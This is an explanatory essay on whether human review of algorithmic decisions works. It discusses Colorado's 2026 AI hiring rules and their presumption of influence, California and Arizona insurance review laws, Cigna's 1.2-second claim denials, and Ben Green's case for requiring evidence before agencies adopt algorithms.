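According to the paper, reviewers must consider all the relevant information, which may include facts the algorithm never received. If they have no discretion to judge what is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an amount look suspiciously large, and a person would quickly recognise the typing error.

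Other examples show how an organisation can undermine a reviewer who has the right information. An interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership may start to doubt that impression if an algorithm has scored the candidate's cover letter at nine, because the interviewer's reasons are harder to express than a score. In another example, a firm that assesses claims for insurers tells both the algorithm's designers and its reviewers not to decide in the customer's favour too often. A person reads each claim, but the firm's instructions may determine the decision.

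The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests asking whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and whether they can disregard, add to or correct its data. The Swiss experiment on maths rankings supports asking the first question, since people who had only the nine facts the model used made its predictions slightly worse. But reviewers don't need extra information in every job. Radiologists usually look at the same images as the software, and their training lets them reject many of its false alarms.

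The paper also warns that reviewers bring their own biases, and that asking people for more information can burden them. It is a guide to designing a review, so an organisation could follow it closely and still not know whether its reviewers correct more errors than they cause.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone further in requiring evidence about individual decisions. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to tools that "materially influence" important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. A tool does so if its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that the law has no general exemption for decisions a person reviews.

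California's privacy rules for automated decisions, which start to apply on the same day, do let human review take a tool outside their scope. They cover a tool only if a business uses its output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

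The Colorado Department of Law began making detailed rules under the state's law with its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and adopted them on 19 November. Staney's recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) quotes the adopted text. The rules presume that a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

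In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

Staney lists the kinds of evidence that count. The records in the second column are examples of how an employer might supply it.

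| Evidence in the employer's favour | Possible record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial information besides the output | Dated interview notes and marks for work samples | Whether the score coloured those marks |
| Enough time for the review | Calendar entries and time stamps | Whether the manager spent the time reading |
| Authority and expertise | Written policy and training records | Whether the manager felt free to disagree |
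| A decision that departed from the output | Log of scores and decisions | Whether the manager had a good reason |

The strongest record would be notes and marks that the manager completed before opening the score. An employer could also hide the scores until the decision was final. The presumption as quoted would then seem not to apply, but the score also could not improve the decision.

The last row of the table could encourage employers to reject a few recommendations at random to make their review look genuine. But ignoring disagreements with the recommendations would also be unreasonable, since they are some of the few visible signs that a manager can make up their own mind.

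The presumption became broader during drafting. The October draft applied it when a decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The adopted wording that Staney quotes does not require a match. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had objected in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that a person might reach the tool's conclusion from separate evidence. It wanted the law to cover only outputs that were a "substantial factor". The objection is partly right, because agreement does not prove influence. But the employer has the interview notes and the applicant does not, which is a good reason to make the employer produce them.

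Rebutting the presumption is also awkward for employers, because they have to argue that a tool they bought to improve hiring made no material difference to it. Many may find it easier to accept that the law covers the tool and give applicants the required notices.

### Records and reviews on request

The Colorado General Assembly requires employers to keep whatever records are "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance for three years after a decision. Its examples are version numbers and logs of changes to the tool. An employer that wants to rebut the presumption will also need evidence about the manager. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) recommends documenting what the tools generate and how managers evaluate it. None of this requires an employer to find out how well the people it hired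 performed or how well those it rejected would have performed.

If a covered tool contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". Staney reports that the employer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review, without help from AI, within 45 days.

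The employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) says that the factors in this decision include the cost, the possible harm to the person and the supply of qualified staff, and that a company must support any refusal with specific evidence.

Review on request takes far less time than reviewing everyone. If 400 people apply for one job and 5% of the 399 rejected applicants ask for a review, the 20 reviews take less than seven hours at 20 minutes each. Reading all 400 applications for six minutes each takes 40 hours. But review on request covers only applicants who complain, and somebody else may have the job by the time a review ends.

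Enforcement may be slow. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming enforcement would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. A court order bars enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on a motion that the AI company xAI, which is challenging the law, may file. As of late November, xAI still had time to file the motion but might not file it, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

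### A 1.2-second review

A required sign-off can involve very little review. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US insurer Cigna used a system that compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for. If they did not match, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

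Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and matched codes without using AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The reviews could still leave a patient or clinic with an unpaid bill.

Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At six minutes each, it would take 30,000 hours, the work of nearly 90 doctors full time for two months. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the speed is strong evidence that the doctors were not examining individual cases. It is weaker evidence that the denials were wrong, because a simple rule might be right about most mismatched claims. A doctor's reading would matter for patients whose records explained why they needed an unusual test.

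Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" and also applies to reviews done after treatment, so those two points in Cigna's reply would not exempt a similar system. Insurers must also periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes to improve its accuracy, which most review laws do not require.

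Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, so signing denials in batches would probably conflict with the law. But neither state sets a minimum time per case, and state insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Colorado's new law would have little effect on these denials, because it exempts health insurers from most of its duties except those related to employment.

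These rules can change an insurer's behaviour even if the doctors catch few errors. Suppose a doctor's time costs $150 an hour. A denial that takes 1.2 seconds costs the insurer five cents, so denying even very small claims is profitable. A six-minute review costs $15, so paying a claim for less than that is cheaper than reviewing and denying it. Both laws require a review only for a refusal, so the extra work encourages insurers to approve claims, whereas the extra work on the Home Office form encourages staff to accept the tool's recommendation.

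### Green's case against relying on review

Green argues that laws like Article 22 can do more harm than good. His argument has five steps:

1. Many policies let governments use algorithms in serious decisions as long as a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if that person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
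4. The policies therefore offer little protection, but they create a false sense of security that makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools.
5. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can shift the blame to the frontline worker who was supposed to catch the mistake.

The evidence about people's abilities is more mixed than this suggests. Staff in Allegheny County overrode many mistaken flags, and in the Colorado child protection trial, children fared somewhat better when teams could consult a score without having to follow it. In Dane County, replacing judges with the score would have made bail decisions less accurate. But Polish clerks hardly ever changed a profile, and many judges in another city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. These cases support Green's objection to assuming that review works, but they do not show that it usually fails.

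Even unreliable review can be worth having, either because reviewers rarely overturn correct predictions or because review serves another purpose, such as respecting people's dignity. A rejected applicant may value the chance to explain a gap in employment to a person, even if the decision doesn't change.

The claim that review policies legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the policies. If an agency would have bought the tool anyway, removing the reviewer only removes a safeguard. If doubtful legislators approved the tool because review was promised, Green is right that the safeguard did harm. The same kind of law can also expose a tool to scrutiny. In the SCHUFA case, the woman used Article 22 to challenge a score whose workings the company would not fully disclose.

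A caseworker who approves a wrong score may take the blame for a fault in the software, as Green fears. But Albright explains the Kentucky results by arguing that a recommendation protected judges from blame and made them more willing to release people. A law could reduce the risk to staff by making the agency responsible for giving them enough time, training and authority, much as Article 26 of the AI Act does.

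### Proof before adoption

Green opposes both banning government algorithms and letting them decide alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. It would publish its written case and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval.

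Colorado's rules allow an employer to show afterwards that a manager really reviewed a candidate, whereas Green would require an agency to show beforehand that such reviews improve decisions. His rule might have stopped the West Midlands model early, because a silent trial on live data could have revealed the fall in precision before officers had to use the dashboard.

Good evidence is hard to gather, however. The Colorado child protection trial took well over a year to produce borderline results, and many agencies are too small to repeat it. Agencies could use results from elsewhere, but these may not hold locally, since judges' skill at overriding predictions seems to differ between courts.

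A smaller test could answer part of the question. On the earlier assumptions, a blind sample and 100 planted flags would take about 260 staff hours, and an agency could run both before the tool affected anyone. If reviewers dismissed 420 false flags and 60 true ones, as in the earlier example, review would be worthwhile unless missing a true case did more than seven times as much harm as acting on a false flag. The public could then debate how to weigh these two harms, which a child protection agency and a car insurer would probably do very differently.
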